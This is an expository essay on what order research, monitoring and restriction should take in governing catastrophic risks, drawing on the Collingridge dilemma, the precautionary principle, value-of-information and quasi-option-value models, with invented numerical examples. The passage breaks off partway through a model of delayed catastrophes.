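# Research, Monitoring and Restriction: What Order Should the Governance of Catastrophic Risks Follow?

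## What are research, monitoring and restriction, and in what order can they come?

Governing a catastrophic risk means deciding what to do about a danger that could kill enormous numbers of people, usually before anyone knows how likely it is. Definitions of "catastrophic" vary. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, counts only threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people, including pandemics, nuclear war, biological weapons, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence. Governments, scientists and companies can research such a danger, monitor for it, or restrict the activity that might cause it. The right order depends on the danger, but a common instinct is to gather information first and restrict later if the information warrants it, because research and monitoring often cost much less than restriction.

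Research is deliberate study meant to reduce uncertainty about a danger or about ways to lessen it. One example is research on solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back to space. When Herzog and Parson surveyed the field in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (2016), it consisted mostly of computer models and laboratory work, with modest funding from governments and some philanthropists. The proposed outdoor experiments would typically disturb the environment less than one long-distance flight does. A funder can cancel a programme like this quickly, but its existing findings will remain.

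Monitoring is repeated observation meant to show whether a danger is appearing or someone is breaking a rule. Civil aviation depends on it. Parson (2016) points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the industry carefully tracks failures that kill nobody. Fatal accidents have declined for decades. Airlines and regulators bear most of the cost, and presumably pass it on to passengers and taxpayers. They could stop monitoring at any time, but that would leave a permanent gap in the record.

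A restriction is a rule or commitment that limits an activity. It can be anything from a condition or licence to a permanent ban. Tighter pollution controls on American coal-fired power stations are a mild example, since the stations kept running. Parson cites estimates by the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, that deaths from the stations' pollution fell from 23,600 a year in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. Plant owners paid for the controls at first and probably passed the cost on to their customers. A legislature can repeal such a rule, but the owners do not get back what they spent on equipment.

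### Four orders

These measures can follow one another in several ways, and each order embodies a guess about the danger.

| Order | What happens to the activity | What the order assumes about the danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learn, then restrict | It continues, and may grow, during the study | Early harm is small or reversible, and control will still work later |
| Restrict permanently at once | It stops for good | The first serious harm could be irreversible, and no likely finding would make the activity worth the risk |
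| Pause while learning | It stops for now, and study goes on | The harm may be grave, but people can learn enough without the activity itself |
| Run all three in parallel | It continues under limits that tighten or loosen with the evidence | Partial limits reduce the danger, and people can watch the activity closely |

Governments learned about car pollution first and restricted it later. Manufacturers had put millions of dirty vehicles on the road before governments made them clean up. Parson thinks such catching up counts as success only where nature can absorb the damage without suddenly collapsing in the meantime. At the other extreme, some scientists want a permanent ban on creating mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Nuclear power comes closest to the parallel order, because operators run reactors with several redundant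 layers of safety while they gain experience.

A moratorium is a temporary halt, with or without a stated condition for ending it. SRM360's *SRM bans and moratoria* distinguishes moratoria from bans by their being temporary, and gives the example of 1974, when researchers stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists have spliced together) over safety worries. The Climate Overshoot Commission, an independent international panel, proposed a moratorium without an end date on large-scale solar geoengineering. Legal Planet's *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering* (2023) reports that the commission named two preconditions for going ahead: enough knowledge from research to support an informed decision, and an adequate framework of governance. The article defends the vagueness of these preconditions, arguing that nobody can specify in advance exactly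 what would satisfy them. That may be so, but the vagueness also means that people who disagree about geoengineering will disagree about when the moratorium can end.

Herzog and Parson sorted twelve historical moratoria by purpose. Some gave people time to assess and manage a risk, while others marked a position in a conflict of principle or served as a bargaining tactic to help reach an agreement. Only the first kind is a pause for learning and fits the table's third row. They also found eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, most of which did not explain what benefit it would bring or how. An article in Just Security lists choices that a proposer has to make, including where permissible research ends and prohibited deployment begins, whether the moratorium covers private actors, and whether it ends on a date, on a condition or by a decision. A moratorium that is supposed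 to end once enough is known will not produce that knowledge if it discourages research as well as deployment.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known argument about timing comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. According to *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), he started from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. Someone must know that the technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and someone must be able to change it to avoid them. Collingridge argued that these conditions rarely hold at the same time. Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* reprints his line, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is obvious, he argued, change has become slow and expensive.

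Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have anticipated the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the changes in social life. By the time Collingridge wrote, the effects were plain, but the car was very hard to change. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Parson adds a political obstacle, since people and firms with an interest in a technology gather around it as it spreads. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) reports that Collingridge found that long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure all make mistakes harder to correct.

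The dilemma is an argument against both learning first and restricting first. Regulators who wait for evidence lose some of their power to restrict while it comes in, but if they restrict early, they do not yet know what to restrict or whether the harm warrants it.

Collingridge gave up on prediction but still thought control was possible. He recommended technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and fix cheaply. Genus and Stirling summarise the practical advice as keeping several technical options open, preferring low fixed costs when the cost of a remedy is unknown, and continuing to scrutinise technologies after they have become entrenched. This approach in effect follows the parallel order in small steps.

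Croy found a problem with the advice to take the most correctable path. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and part of that cost is monitoring. If nobody in 1908 could foresee what cars would do to the air, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring those effects. A developer therefore cannot tell which path is most correctable, or how much to spend on correctability. Croy's own answer is that ignorance comes in degrees. Someone assessing the electric car in 1990 could forecast far more than someone assessing the petrol car in 1908, and most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late.

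The later record favours Croy on this. Parson reviewed about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found that new technologies often do harm through old mechanisms. Regulators who understand combustion, for example, can predict much of what a new engine will emit. In most of the slow and bitter cases, scientists had discovered a new mechanism of harm in something already widely used: smog from car exhaust in the 1950s, the destruction of ozone by chlorofluorocarbons (then common industrial chemicals) in the 1970s, and hormone disruption by synthetic chemicals in the 1990s. Parson expects a new mechanism to predict difficulty better than a new technology does. He also counts nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the worst case of all, as a success so far, because a small number of competent operators could build in precaution without fully understanding the risks. He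 concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge the danger of rare, severe accidents.

### The precautionary principle

The dilemma leaves open what to do while knowledge is missing. States gave a partial answer in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). They agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation.

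On the weak reading, which stays close to that text, states may not use uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, but they may still reject a measure because it costs too much for what it achieves. The same declaration also has provisions on information. Principle 17 calls for impact assessments of proposed activities that are likely to do significant environmental harm, and Principle 19 calls for early notice to other states that those activities might harm. A government could follow all of these principles and still learn more before it restricts an activity, as long as it uses cost-effective protection in the meantime.

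The strong reading requires action whenever there is a credible threat of grave harm, and whoever wants to carry on the activity must show that it is safe. In January 1998, scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists meeting at the Wingspread centre in Wisconsin endorsed a version that shifts the burden of proof in this way. The strong reading leads to an immediate restriction, or to a pause that only proof of safety can end.

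Phillips-Robins rejects the precautionary principle for catastrophic risks. Its defenders often appeal to deep uncertainty, meaning that nobody can assign a numerical probability to some events. John Maynard Keynes gave the prospect of a European war as an example in 1937. Phillips-Robins replies, following the economist Milton Friedman, that people who decline to name a probability still act as if they had one. Someone whose friend suggests a restaurant during an outbreak must either go or stay home, and a regulator faces the same kind of choice. Phillips-Robins also finds the principle indeterminate in practice. For example, deploying geoengineering might disrupt the climate, but forbidding it might leave the world without a fast way to slow severe heating, and precaution alone does not settle which risk to guard against. He would have agencies quantify costs and benefits and also explain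 their reasoning in words, because estimates based on tiny probabilities of enormous losses are fragile.

This objection is serious for the strong reading but much less damaging to the weak one, which already requires some comparison of costs and benefits to judge whether a measure is "cost-effective". Economists have also found reasons to resist delay. Gollier and Treich (2008), in *Precautionary principle*, read the principle as a claim about timing, namely that the prospect of scientific progress should not justify putting off prevention. They identify three effects in economic theory that may support this claim, one of which rests on option value, the value of keeping a choice open. They also warn that interested parties can exploit missing evidence, for instance to keep out foreign competitors.

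### Checking the claim of low cost

The case for gathering information first depends on research carrying little risk, which is not always true. Parson counted three occasions in about four decades when some experts feared that human activity might threaten civilisation or human survival, and each time the suspected source was research itself: the first recombinant DNA experiments, attempts to make lethal influenza viruses spread between mammals, and collisions in new particle accelerators. Influenza research carries another risk, because people could misuse a published method for making a virus more transmissible. Parson noted that gene-editing kits were already on sale for about $200. He saw only two broad options for capabilities that spread so widely: to intervene earlier, in research and innovation, or to give up and hope.

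Research can also create the entrenchment that Collingridge described. Herzog and Parson report a concern that a geoengineering trial large enough to be informative would also be large enough to create interests that resist control. Some critics also worry that the prospect of a technical fix might weaken efforts to cut emissions. These are hypotheses, and laboratory and modelling work had gone ahead with little controversy. Still, "research" seems too broad a category for a single estimate of its drawbacks, because it covers both computer models and field trials.

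Monitoring costs more when there are more people to watch. Nuclear reactors are few, large and run by organisations that already keep records. Watching thousands of hobbyists who edit microbes at home would be harder, and might mean inspecting houses or tracing purchases. Parson observes that where harm depends on how people use a technology, monitoring and enforcement are more dispersed and conflict with claims of liberty.

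Some restrictions require little sacrifice. In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, adopted an amendment to prohibit marine geoengineering, with an exception for legitimate research on ocean fertilisation under a national permit. They gave up little, because evidence was growing that ocean fertilisation would not work as a climate measure. Restricting something that nobody yet sells or depends on often involves little sacrifice too, which is the hopeful side of Collingridge's argument. Other protective measures do serious harm even when they succeed. The evacuation around the Fukushima reactors in 2011 kept public radiation exposure very low, but by Parson's account the disruption itself led to roughly fifty deaths among ill and elderly people.

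### What learning first depends on

Even where information is cheap, gathering it first protects people only under three conditions.

The evidence has to be able to arrive before the harm is irreversible and while control is still possible. Routine air pollution met this condition fairly well, because it grew with the number of sources and gave regulators years of data. Evidence about rare, severe accidents is less likely to arrive in time, because most people who run the systems where they can happen will never see one.

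Someone has to be able to recognise the evidence for what it is, which is harder when the mechanism of harm is new. Experts can add to the difficulty. Genus and Stirling recount Collingridge's case of lead in the 1930s, when one dominant authority's findings set an erroneous threshold for safe exposure.

Someone also has to act on the evidence. Parson writes that scientists had known the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century, and had confirmed its potential importance two to three decades before it reached the policy agenda. He also draws on Donald Ludwig and colleagues, who argued in 1993 that when the science on a fishery is uncertain, political pressure leads to a larger catch, whatever the law is meant to do.

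The conditions multiply. Let *a* be the probability that evidence arrives in time, *r* the probability that people recognise it if it does, and *s* the probability that they then respond adequately. The probability that learning first leads to protection through this route is

*P* = *a* × *r* × *s*.

If each were 0.8, for illustration, *P* would be about 0.51. If better instruments raised *a* and *r* to 1 but the chance of a response were only 0.3, *P* would be 0.3.

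## What is information worth before a restriction is decided?

Deciding whether to learn or restrict first requires weighing the possible gains and losses as well as the chance that learning leads to protection. A low chance can be good enough if the study is inexpensive and the activity valuable, but even a high chance can be too low if a single failure would be ruinous. Decision theorists make this comparison using the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it.

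Information has decision value only if some possible result would change the choice. If a government would ban an activity whatever a study found, the study might still satisfy curiosity or reassure the public, but it could not improve the decision.

### Perfect and imperfect information

Suppose a regulator has to choose an action *a*, either permitting an activity or restricting it, without knowing *θ*, which stands for whether the danger is real. Each combination has a cost *C*(*a*, *θ*). E denotes an expected value, meaning an average weighted by probability. A regulator who learns nothing more picks the action with the lowest expected cost, while one who learns *θ* first picks the cheapest action in each case. The expected value of perfect information is the difference:

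EVPI = minₐ E[*C*(*a*, *θ*)] − E[minₐ *C*(*a*, *θ*)]

Boncompte Pons (2018) traces the concept to Szaniawski, who in 1967 defined it as the highest price a decision-maker would pay for perfect information.

Real studies are sometimes wrong. If a study gives a result *y*, the regulator updates the probability of danger and then picks the cheapest action. The expected value of this imperfect information is

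EVII = minₐ E[*C*(*a*, *θ*)] − E[minₐ E[*C*(*a*, *θ*) | *y*]]

The value of a study's information, before subtracting the study's price, cannot be negative because the regulator can ignore the result. It is zero if the same action is cheapest whatever the result. It also cannot exceed the value of perfect information, so TreeAge's *Expected value of perfect information (EVPI)*, a guide for users of decision software, recommends that value as the most to pay for information. The guide adds that perfect information lets people predict an event but not control it.

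The following example illustrates this with invented numbers, in arbitrary units, and ignores discounting. There is a 10% chance that the danger is real. If it is real and the activity continues, a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000. A permanent restriction prevents the catastrophe but causes a loss of 40.

Without a study, the regulator would lose an expected 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 by permitting and 40 by restricting, so it restricts. With an instant and perfect answer, it would restrict only in the 10% of cases where the danger is real, for an expected loss of 0.1 × 40 = 4. The answer is therefore worth up to 40 − 4 = 36.

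Now suppose the instant answer can be wrong. The test detects 90% of real dangers but raises an alarm over 10% of harmless activities. The probability of an alarm is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so restricting after an alarm adds 0.18 × 40 = 7.2 to the expected loss. Missed dangers add 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The total is 17.2, so the test is worth 40 − 17.2 = 22.8.

If the test detects only 60% of real dangers, it is worth nothing, because the result doesn't change the regulator's decision. After a clean result, the chance of danger is still 0.04 / 0.85, or about 4.7%, and the expected loss from permitting is about 47. Restricting costs 40, so the regulator restricts after a clean result as well as after an alarm.

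### When the study takes time

Studies usually take months or years, and the regulator has to decide whether to restrict the activity in the meantime. In the example, the study costs 2, and of the restriction's cost of 40, 8 falls in the study period and 32 afterwards. If the danger is real and the activity continues during the study, there is a probability *h* that the catastrophe happens before the study ends. *h* has to include any catastrophe that people set in motion during the study but notice only later.

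A further assumption is that if the activity runs during the study and the regulator restricts it afterwards, the restriction costs the full 40 instead of 32, because people have invested in the activity by then. This is a mild version of the entrenchment that Collingridge described.

With a perfect study, the three orders have these expected costs:

- Restricting permanently at once costs 40.
- Pausing while studying costs 8 for the pause, 2 for the study, and 32 more in the 10% of cases where the danger is real: 8 + 2 + 0.1 × 32 = 13.2.
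- Permitting while studying costs 2 for the study. If the danger is real, the loss is either 1,000, with probability *h*, or the cost of a late restriction: 2 + 0.1 × [1,000*h* + 40(1 − *h*)] = 6 + 96*h*.

Permitting while studying results in a smaller loss than pausing if 6 + 96*h* < 13.2, which means *h* < 7.5%. Above that, the pause is best. Immediate permanent restriction is never best here, although it beats permitting while studying once *h* passes about 35%. The result is not very sensitive to the assumption about entrenchment: if the loss from a late restriction were only 32, the break-even value of *h* would be about 8.3%.

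The 7.5% chance of a catastrophe during the study applies only if the danger is real. The overall chance would be 0.75%, which is still enough to cancel the savings from not pausing.

### When the study can err

Now let the study err. It raises false alarms over 10% of harmless activities and detects a share *s* of real dangers, and *h* is 5%. The cost of permitting while studying has four parts:

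- The study costs 2.
- A catastrophe during the study adds 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5.
- A real danger that has not yet struck leads to a restriction if the study detects it and to a catastrophe if it does not: 0.1 × 0.95 × [40*s* + 1,000(1 − *s*)] = 95 − 91.2*s*.
- False alarms add 0.9 × 0.1 × 40 = 3.6.

The total is 105.6 − 91.2*s*. The calculation for a pause is similar, except that no catastrophe can occur during the study and the remaining restriction costs 32.

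| Order | Study detects 80% of real dangers | Study detects 70% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict permanently at once | 40 | 40 |
| Pause while studying | 35.4 | 42.0 |
| Permit while studying | 32.6 | 41.8 |

Learning first is better than restricting immediately if accuracy is above about 72%. A modest drop in accuracy, from 80% to 70%, reverses the order because the loss from each missed danger is 25 times the loss from a restriction.

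The figure for the pause is 42.0 because the study's result could not change the regulator's choice. If the study detects 70% of real dangers, a clean result still leaves a 3.6% chance of danger, so permitting would carry an expected loss of about 36. Keeping the restriction would add a loss of only 32. The regulator would therefore keep it after any result and gain nothing from the 2 spent on the study.

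False alarms matter less because they lead only to an unneeded restriction. Here they add 3.6, while detecting 80% of real dangers instead of 70% is worth about 9. These figures ignore any loss of trust after repeated false alarms, which could make people less willing to respond to the next alarm.

### Quasi-option value

Environmental economists have studied the advantage of keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that uncertainty can reduce the net benefits of an activity with environmental costs, and that efficient policy in such cases generally involves some restriction. Henry independently reached a similar result the same year, treating development as all or nothing.

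In the standard two-period model, a planner can develop a tract of wild land now or leave it alone. Development cannot be undone. If the planner leaves the land alone, they face the same choice in the second period, when they know what the wild land is worth. A conventional cost-benefit analysis compares the average benefits of developing now with the average benefits of preserving the land for good. It leaves out the option of preserving the land now and developing it later only if it turns out to have little value if left wild.

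Quasi-option value is the extra value of avoiding the irreversible step now because one may learn more before deciding later. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, express it in terms of second-period benefits *B*, where 0 means leaving the land wild and 1 means developing it:

QOV = E[max{*B*(0, *θ*), *B*(1, *θ*)}] − max{E[*B*(0, *θ*)], E[*B*(1, *θ*)]}

This formula has the same form as the value of perfect information, with benefits in place of costs, but it applies only if the planner has held off in the first period. If development is so lucrative that the planner should go ahead now regardless, information has no decision value because it cannot change the choice. The formula can still give a positive number for what learning would have been worth to a planner who waited. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, therefore treats the two as distinct,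 and notes that some of his conclusions need modifying if the planner can develop any fraction of the land.

In the invented example, a pause without learning ends in the same restriction and costs 40. A pause with a free and perfect study costs 8 + 3.2 = 11.2. The quasi-option value of the pause is the difference, 28.8. Including the study's cost of 2 raises the total to 13.2 and reduces the gain to 26.8.

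Fisher and Hanemann also worked through a partly hypothetical case about a wild relative of maize from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant might help breeders produce a perennial crop, and developing its habitat would destroy that chance. They assumed a 25% probability that preservation would bring any benefit. Although expected future benefits were $3.111 billion from development and $0.763 billion from preservation, the option value was still $0.328 billion. Developing now would be justified only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than this option value.

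Quasi-option value is easy to misuse. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress that it corrects the common error of replacing uncertain quantities with their averages even though the decision can wait, so an analyst who has already modelled the later choice properly should not add it again. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action may still be worth taking, since irreversibility only lowers the benefits that go into the comparison.

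It does not always favour restriction either. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that climate policy involves irreversibility on both sides, because emission controls have sunk costs and some of the warming is permanent. Similarly, in the invented example, permanent restriction gives up the activity's benefits, while permitting the activity risks a catastrophe. The pause avoids both commitments, but it costs 8, which is worthwhile only if the regulator can learn something from the study. The OECD chapter notes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

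There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. But Corrigan and colleagues surveyed 158 people about improving water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, and found that the compensation people wanted for giving up a year in which to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. Neither case is close to a global catastrophe, so we can infer little from them about how large quasi-option value would be for one.

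### Two meanings of option value

Dixit and Pindyck developed a related idea for business investment, in which a company can build a factory now or wait for news about the market. People often treat the two ideas as the same. Fisher compared them in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) and claimed in the version published in 2000 that they were equivalent. Mensink and Requate rejected the claim in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*.

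*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) uses a two-period model to distinguish quasi-option value from the Dixit-Pindyck value. Quasi-option value measures what learning adds if the decision-maker postpones the project. The Dixit-Pindyck value measures how much the decision-maker gains from being able to wait and learn, rather than having to choose now or never.

In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 up front and pays either 4 or 0 with equal probability. Doing it now has a net present value of −1 + 2 = 1. Waiting one period multiplies all later costs and benefits by a discount factor *β*, which is less than 1. The steps are:

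- Waiting without learning, and then going ahead anyway, is worth *β*. Traeger calls this the simple option value.
- Waiting with learning means going ahead only if the payoff will be 4. This is worth ½ × 3*β* = 1.5*β*.
- The quasi-option value is the difference between these, 0.5*β*.
- The Dixit-Pindyck value is what waiting adds over doing the project now, 1.5*β* − 1, or zero if that is negative.

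With *β* = 0.9, the quasi-option value is 0.45 and the Dixit-Pindyck value is 0.35. Under both methods, waiting is better if *β* is above two thirds. Comparing only the quasi-option value of 0.45 with the net present value of 1 would make going ahead look better, but this omits the simple option value of 0.9, which brings the full value of waiting to 1.35. Traeger thinks the Dixit-Pindyck value is probably the more straightforward decision rule, while the quasi-option value and simple option value together are more informative about why waiting helps. The latter approach seems more useful to a regulator choosing between a pause and a study, because it separates the value of the study from the value of the delay itself.

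### Waiting and testing

The discussion so far has covered learning by waiting, where information arrives whether or not anyone carries on the activity. Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 paper contrasts this with cases where only development produces the information. Drilling exploratory wells, for example, may be the only way to find out whether a seabed holds commercial quantities of oil. But biologists can study the medicinal properties of plants without clearing the forest, and Fisher and Hanemann think most environmental uncertainty can likewise be reduced without development.

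Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, put both kinds of learning into one model. Their waiting value is the gain from being able to decide in stages when information may arrive by itself, compared with one fixed decision now. Their testing value is the further gain when carrying out some of the activity may also produce information. The chance of learning the truth before the second decision is

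*π* = *q* + *λ* × (share developed),

where *q* is the chance that the information arrives anyway and *λ* is the extra chance from developing everything.

Attanasi and Montesano show that the option to test does not always lead to more development. In one of their illustrations, good and bad outcomes of preservation are equally likely, *q* is one half and *λ* is one third. Using those probabilities, suppose that the later loss from preserving in the bad case is larger than the gain in the good case, so that without new information the planner would develop everything in the second period. If preserving the whole area in the first period costs 20% of the later gain in the good case, a planner who can only wait preserves all of it, while one who can also test preserves 65%. If the cost rises to 30%, the planner who can only wait develops everything, but the one who can also test preserves 35%.

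Testing therefore reduces preservation when preserving means giving up little, and increases it when preserving means giving up a lot. The testing value also rises with *q*, the probability that time brings the answer, because a planner who may learn by waiting can keep the test small. If development is no more likely than time to bring the answer (*λ* ≤ *q*), a planner with both sources of information preserves at least as much as one with neither.

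For catastrophic risks, this supports small-scale trials over an all-or-nothing choice, but only where limiting the scale also limits the harm. In the model, losses grow in proportion to the area developed. A field trial of a substance that soon breaks down may roughly fit that assumption, but a trial of an organism that can reproduce does not, since a small release could do as much harm as a large one.

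### Unbounded losses and guessed probabilities

The strictest critics would object to the whole method, because nobody knows figures such as the 10% and the 1,000. Catastrophic losses may follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme events are much more common than under a bell curve. Phillips-Robins gives the example of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, whose largest monthly rise between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%. Under a bell curve with the same mean and spread, the expected largest rise would be about 16%. Pandemics are fat-tailed too, and the deadliest account for most of the deaths.

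The economist Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails can make cost-benefit analysis unusable. Under certain assumptions about uncertainty and aversion to risk, his "dismal theorem" makes the expected loss from climate change infinite, which implies that society should give up almost all its income to avoid it. Every option that leaves any chance of catastrophe then has the same infinite expected loss, so comparing them on that basis is pointless.

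Phillips-Robins replies that the loss has a limit, because nothing can be worse than human extinction, and that people do trade some risk of death against other things they value. He admits that this reply is incomplete, because the result then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limit. The legal scholar Richard Posner's "minimum estimate" for extinction, $600 trillion, is far below many others. A tiny, speculative probability can also dominate the calculation. If the loss is large enough, the mere suggestion that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth would justify a ban. Phillips-Robins argues that analysts should give an extravagant estimate less weight than their general experience of similar claims.

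If the loss from the catastrophe in the invented example rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the loss from a pause with a perfect study is still 13.2, because the catastrophe never happens. But permitting the activity while studying it is now best only if *h* is below about 0.7%. The objection therefore greatly weakens the case for letting the activity continue but does little to weaken the case for a pause with a perfect study.

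Guessed probabilities are easier to handle, because the regulator can try a range of values and see whether the ranking changes. The value at which it changes is the break-even value. If the chance that the danger is real is 5% instead of 10%, permitting beats pausing as long as *h* is below 15.8%, and if the chance is 20%, the limit falls to 3.3%. People who disagree about the exact chance of danger may still agree on which side of these limits *h* lies.

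If they cannot agree on that either, they can look for a robust choice, one that does acceptably well across the whole range. The table again uses a loss of 1,000 from a catastrophe and a perfect study, with the chance of danger ranging from 5% to 20% and *h* from 1% to 20%.

| Order | Lowest expected cost | Highest expected cost | Largest excess over the cheapest order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
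| Restrict permanently at once | 40 | 40 | 35.5 |
| Pause while studying | 11.6 | 16.4 | 7.1 |
| Permit while studying | 4.5 | 48.4 | 32.0 |

The pause is sometimes worse than permitting, but never by much. This method is less extreme than the rule of always avoiding the worst conceivable outcome. Phillips-Robins criticises that rule because it would reject a life-saving heart drug over a 0.001% chance of a hidden defect. Someone must still decide which values belong in the range, and that decision is itself a rough judgement about probability. The OECD chapter argues that waiting may be worthwhile even when nobody can yet state the probabilities, because waiting can reveal them.

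The objection is strongest when the study is imperfect and the possible loss is very large. With the same 10% rate of false alarms, and a loss of 1,000 from a catastrophe, a pause to study beats permanent restriction only if the study detects more than about 75% of real dangers. The study must detect more than 97.6% if the loss is 10,000, and more than 99.8% if it is 100,000. If nobody could show that a study misses so few real dangers, a clean result would not justify lifting the restriction, and the expected value of the study would be zero however little it cost.

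## When does waiting for evidence cost more than it saves?

Waiting for a study risks irreversible damage, but restricting early can require spending that can't be recovered. Climate policy involves both. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) quotes a 1995 statement of the choice by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. If countries cut emissions quickly, they may scrap equipment early and then learn that they did not need to, but if they cut slowly, they may have to cut much faster later and scrap even more. In some economic models the irreversible damage matters more, and in others the unrecoverable spending does. Gollier and colleagues mention a "textbook model of global warming", by Ulph and Ulph, in which irreversible damage can justify higher emissions today.

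### Why expected learning does not always justify caution

Because of quasi-option value, a planner who expects to learn more has a reason to avoid an irreversible step. Gollier and colleagues asked whether the prospect of learning still favours caution when the harm comes from a stock that builds up, such as carbon dioxide in the air or asbestos in the lungs.

In Gollier and colleagues' model, people consume a good in two periods and suffer any harm in the second. The harm is proportional to the total amount consumed, minus whatever has decayed. The researchers compare two economies that face the same risk at the start, but in one, scientists will learn more about the harm before the second period. The question is whether people in that economy should consume less in the first period.

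The prospect of better information has two opposing effects on how much people consume now. People can expect to be better off because they will be able to adjust their later consumption to what they learn, and this makes them more willing to consume now. But their future exposure also becomes more variable, because they will consume a lot after good news and little after bad. People who prepare for uncertainty will therefore consume less now.

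Which effect wins depends on the utility function *v*, which describes how much people value each level of consumption. Risk aversion, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, measures how much they dislike a gamble. Prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how much they save to prepare for one. Better information reduces early consumption only if

*P* ≥ 2*A*.

This condition is sufficient if the risk is small, if the harm has only two possible levels of severity, or if *v* belongs to a standard family of functions. For the most common functions in that family, the condition is that relative risk aversion is at most 1. Published estimates range from 0.1 to 100, so it is unclear whether the condition holds.

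In a numerical example with high prudence, good information reduces first-period consumption from 10 to 4. If people also cannot remove the substance faster than it decays, consumption falls below 2. With logarithmic utility, where *P* = 2*A*, information doesn't change first-period consumption unless that limit on removal matters. Gollier and colleagues suggest that this may be why learning hardly affected the best policy in several climate models with logarithmic utility. With low prudence, information increases first-period consumption if there is no limit on removal and can raise or lower it if there is.

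These results concern only the extra effect of expecting to learn. A planner with low prudence may still have good reason to cut emissions now, because the expected damage is large. The model also has no threshold beyond which a disaster becomes inevitable, although such thresholds are usually the main worry with catastrophic risks.

### A catastrophe that may already have begun

In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) build their model around an unknown threshold. Their opening example is the Greenland ice sheet, which would probably melt much faster beyond some amount of warming. Nobody knows how much, and the world may already have passed that point.

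The planner in their model controls a stock, such as cumulative emissions or the number of infected people. Pushing the stock above the threshold triggers a catastrophe, which occurs after a random delay. The planner can't see the trigger, only the catastrophe when it occurs. Raising the stock to a new record is therefore an experiment whose result may arrive years later, while returning to an earlier level triggers nothing new.

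Liski and Salanié use the term "legacy of the past" for the probability that earlier steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has occurred yet. Suppose that this probability starts at *p*, that the delay follows an exponential distribution with an average of *m* years, and that the stock reaches no new record. By Bayes' rule, the legacy after *t* quiet years is

legacy = *p*e^(−*t*/*m*) / (1 − *p* + *p*e^(−*t*/*m*)).

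For example, if there is a 20% chance that a catastrophe has already been triggered, and the average delay is ten years, a triggered catastrophe has a 37% chance of showing no sign for ten years. The probability of a trigger followed by ten quiet years is therefore about 0.074, and the probability of no trigger is 0.8. After ten quiet years, the legacy is 0.074 / 0.874, or about 8.4%, which is a little less than half of the original 20%.

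| Quiet years | Legacy if the delay averages 10 years | Legacy if the delay averages 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 11.4% |
| 30 | 1.2% | 8.4% |

The speed of past growth matters too. Suppose an activity has grown in two steps, each with a 10% prior chance of crossing the threshold. If both steps happened twenty years ago and the delay averages ten years, the legacy is now 3.3%. If one happened twenty years ago and the other has just happened, it is 12.4%. The activity is the same size in both cases, but in the second there has been no time to see whether the recent step crossed the threshold.

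Liski and Salanié chose the exponential distribution to keep the model tractable. This choice somewhat favors waiting for evidence, because it assumes a catastrophe can appear at any time after the trigger, which makes every quiet year at least slightly reassuring. If the harm could not appear for the first fifteen years, ten quiet years after the trigger would provide no evidence, and the legacy would still be 20%.

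### Caution or fatalism

What should a planner do about a large legacy? Liski and Salanié answer by comparing two target levels for the stock. *Q*ᴰ is the level to aim for if a catastrophe is certainly on its way, and *Q*ᴱ is the level at which to stop growing if it certainly has not been triggered. Let *G*(*Q*) be the net gain from raising the stock slightly, leaving catastrophes aside, and let *D*(*Q*) be the damage from a catastrophe that occurs when the stock is at *Q*. With *α* as the yearly rate at which a triggered catastrophe occurs and *ρ* as the discount rate, the targets satisfy:

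- at *Q*ᴰ, *G*(*Q*) = [*α*/(*α* + *ρ*)] × *D*′(*Q*);
- at *Q*ᴱ, *G*(*Q*) = [*α*/(*α* + *ρ*)] × *H*(*Q*) × *D*(*Q*).

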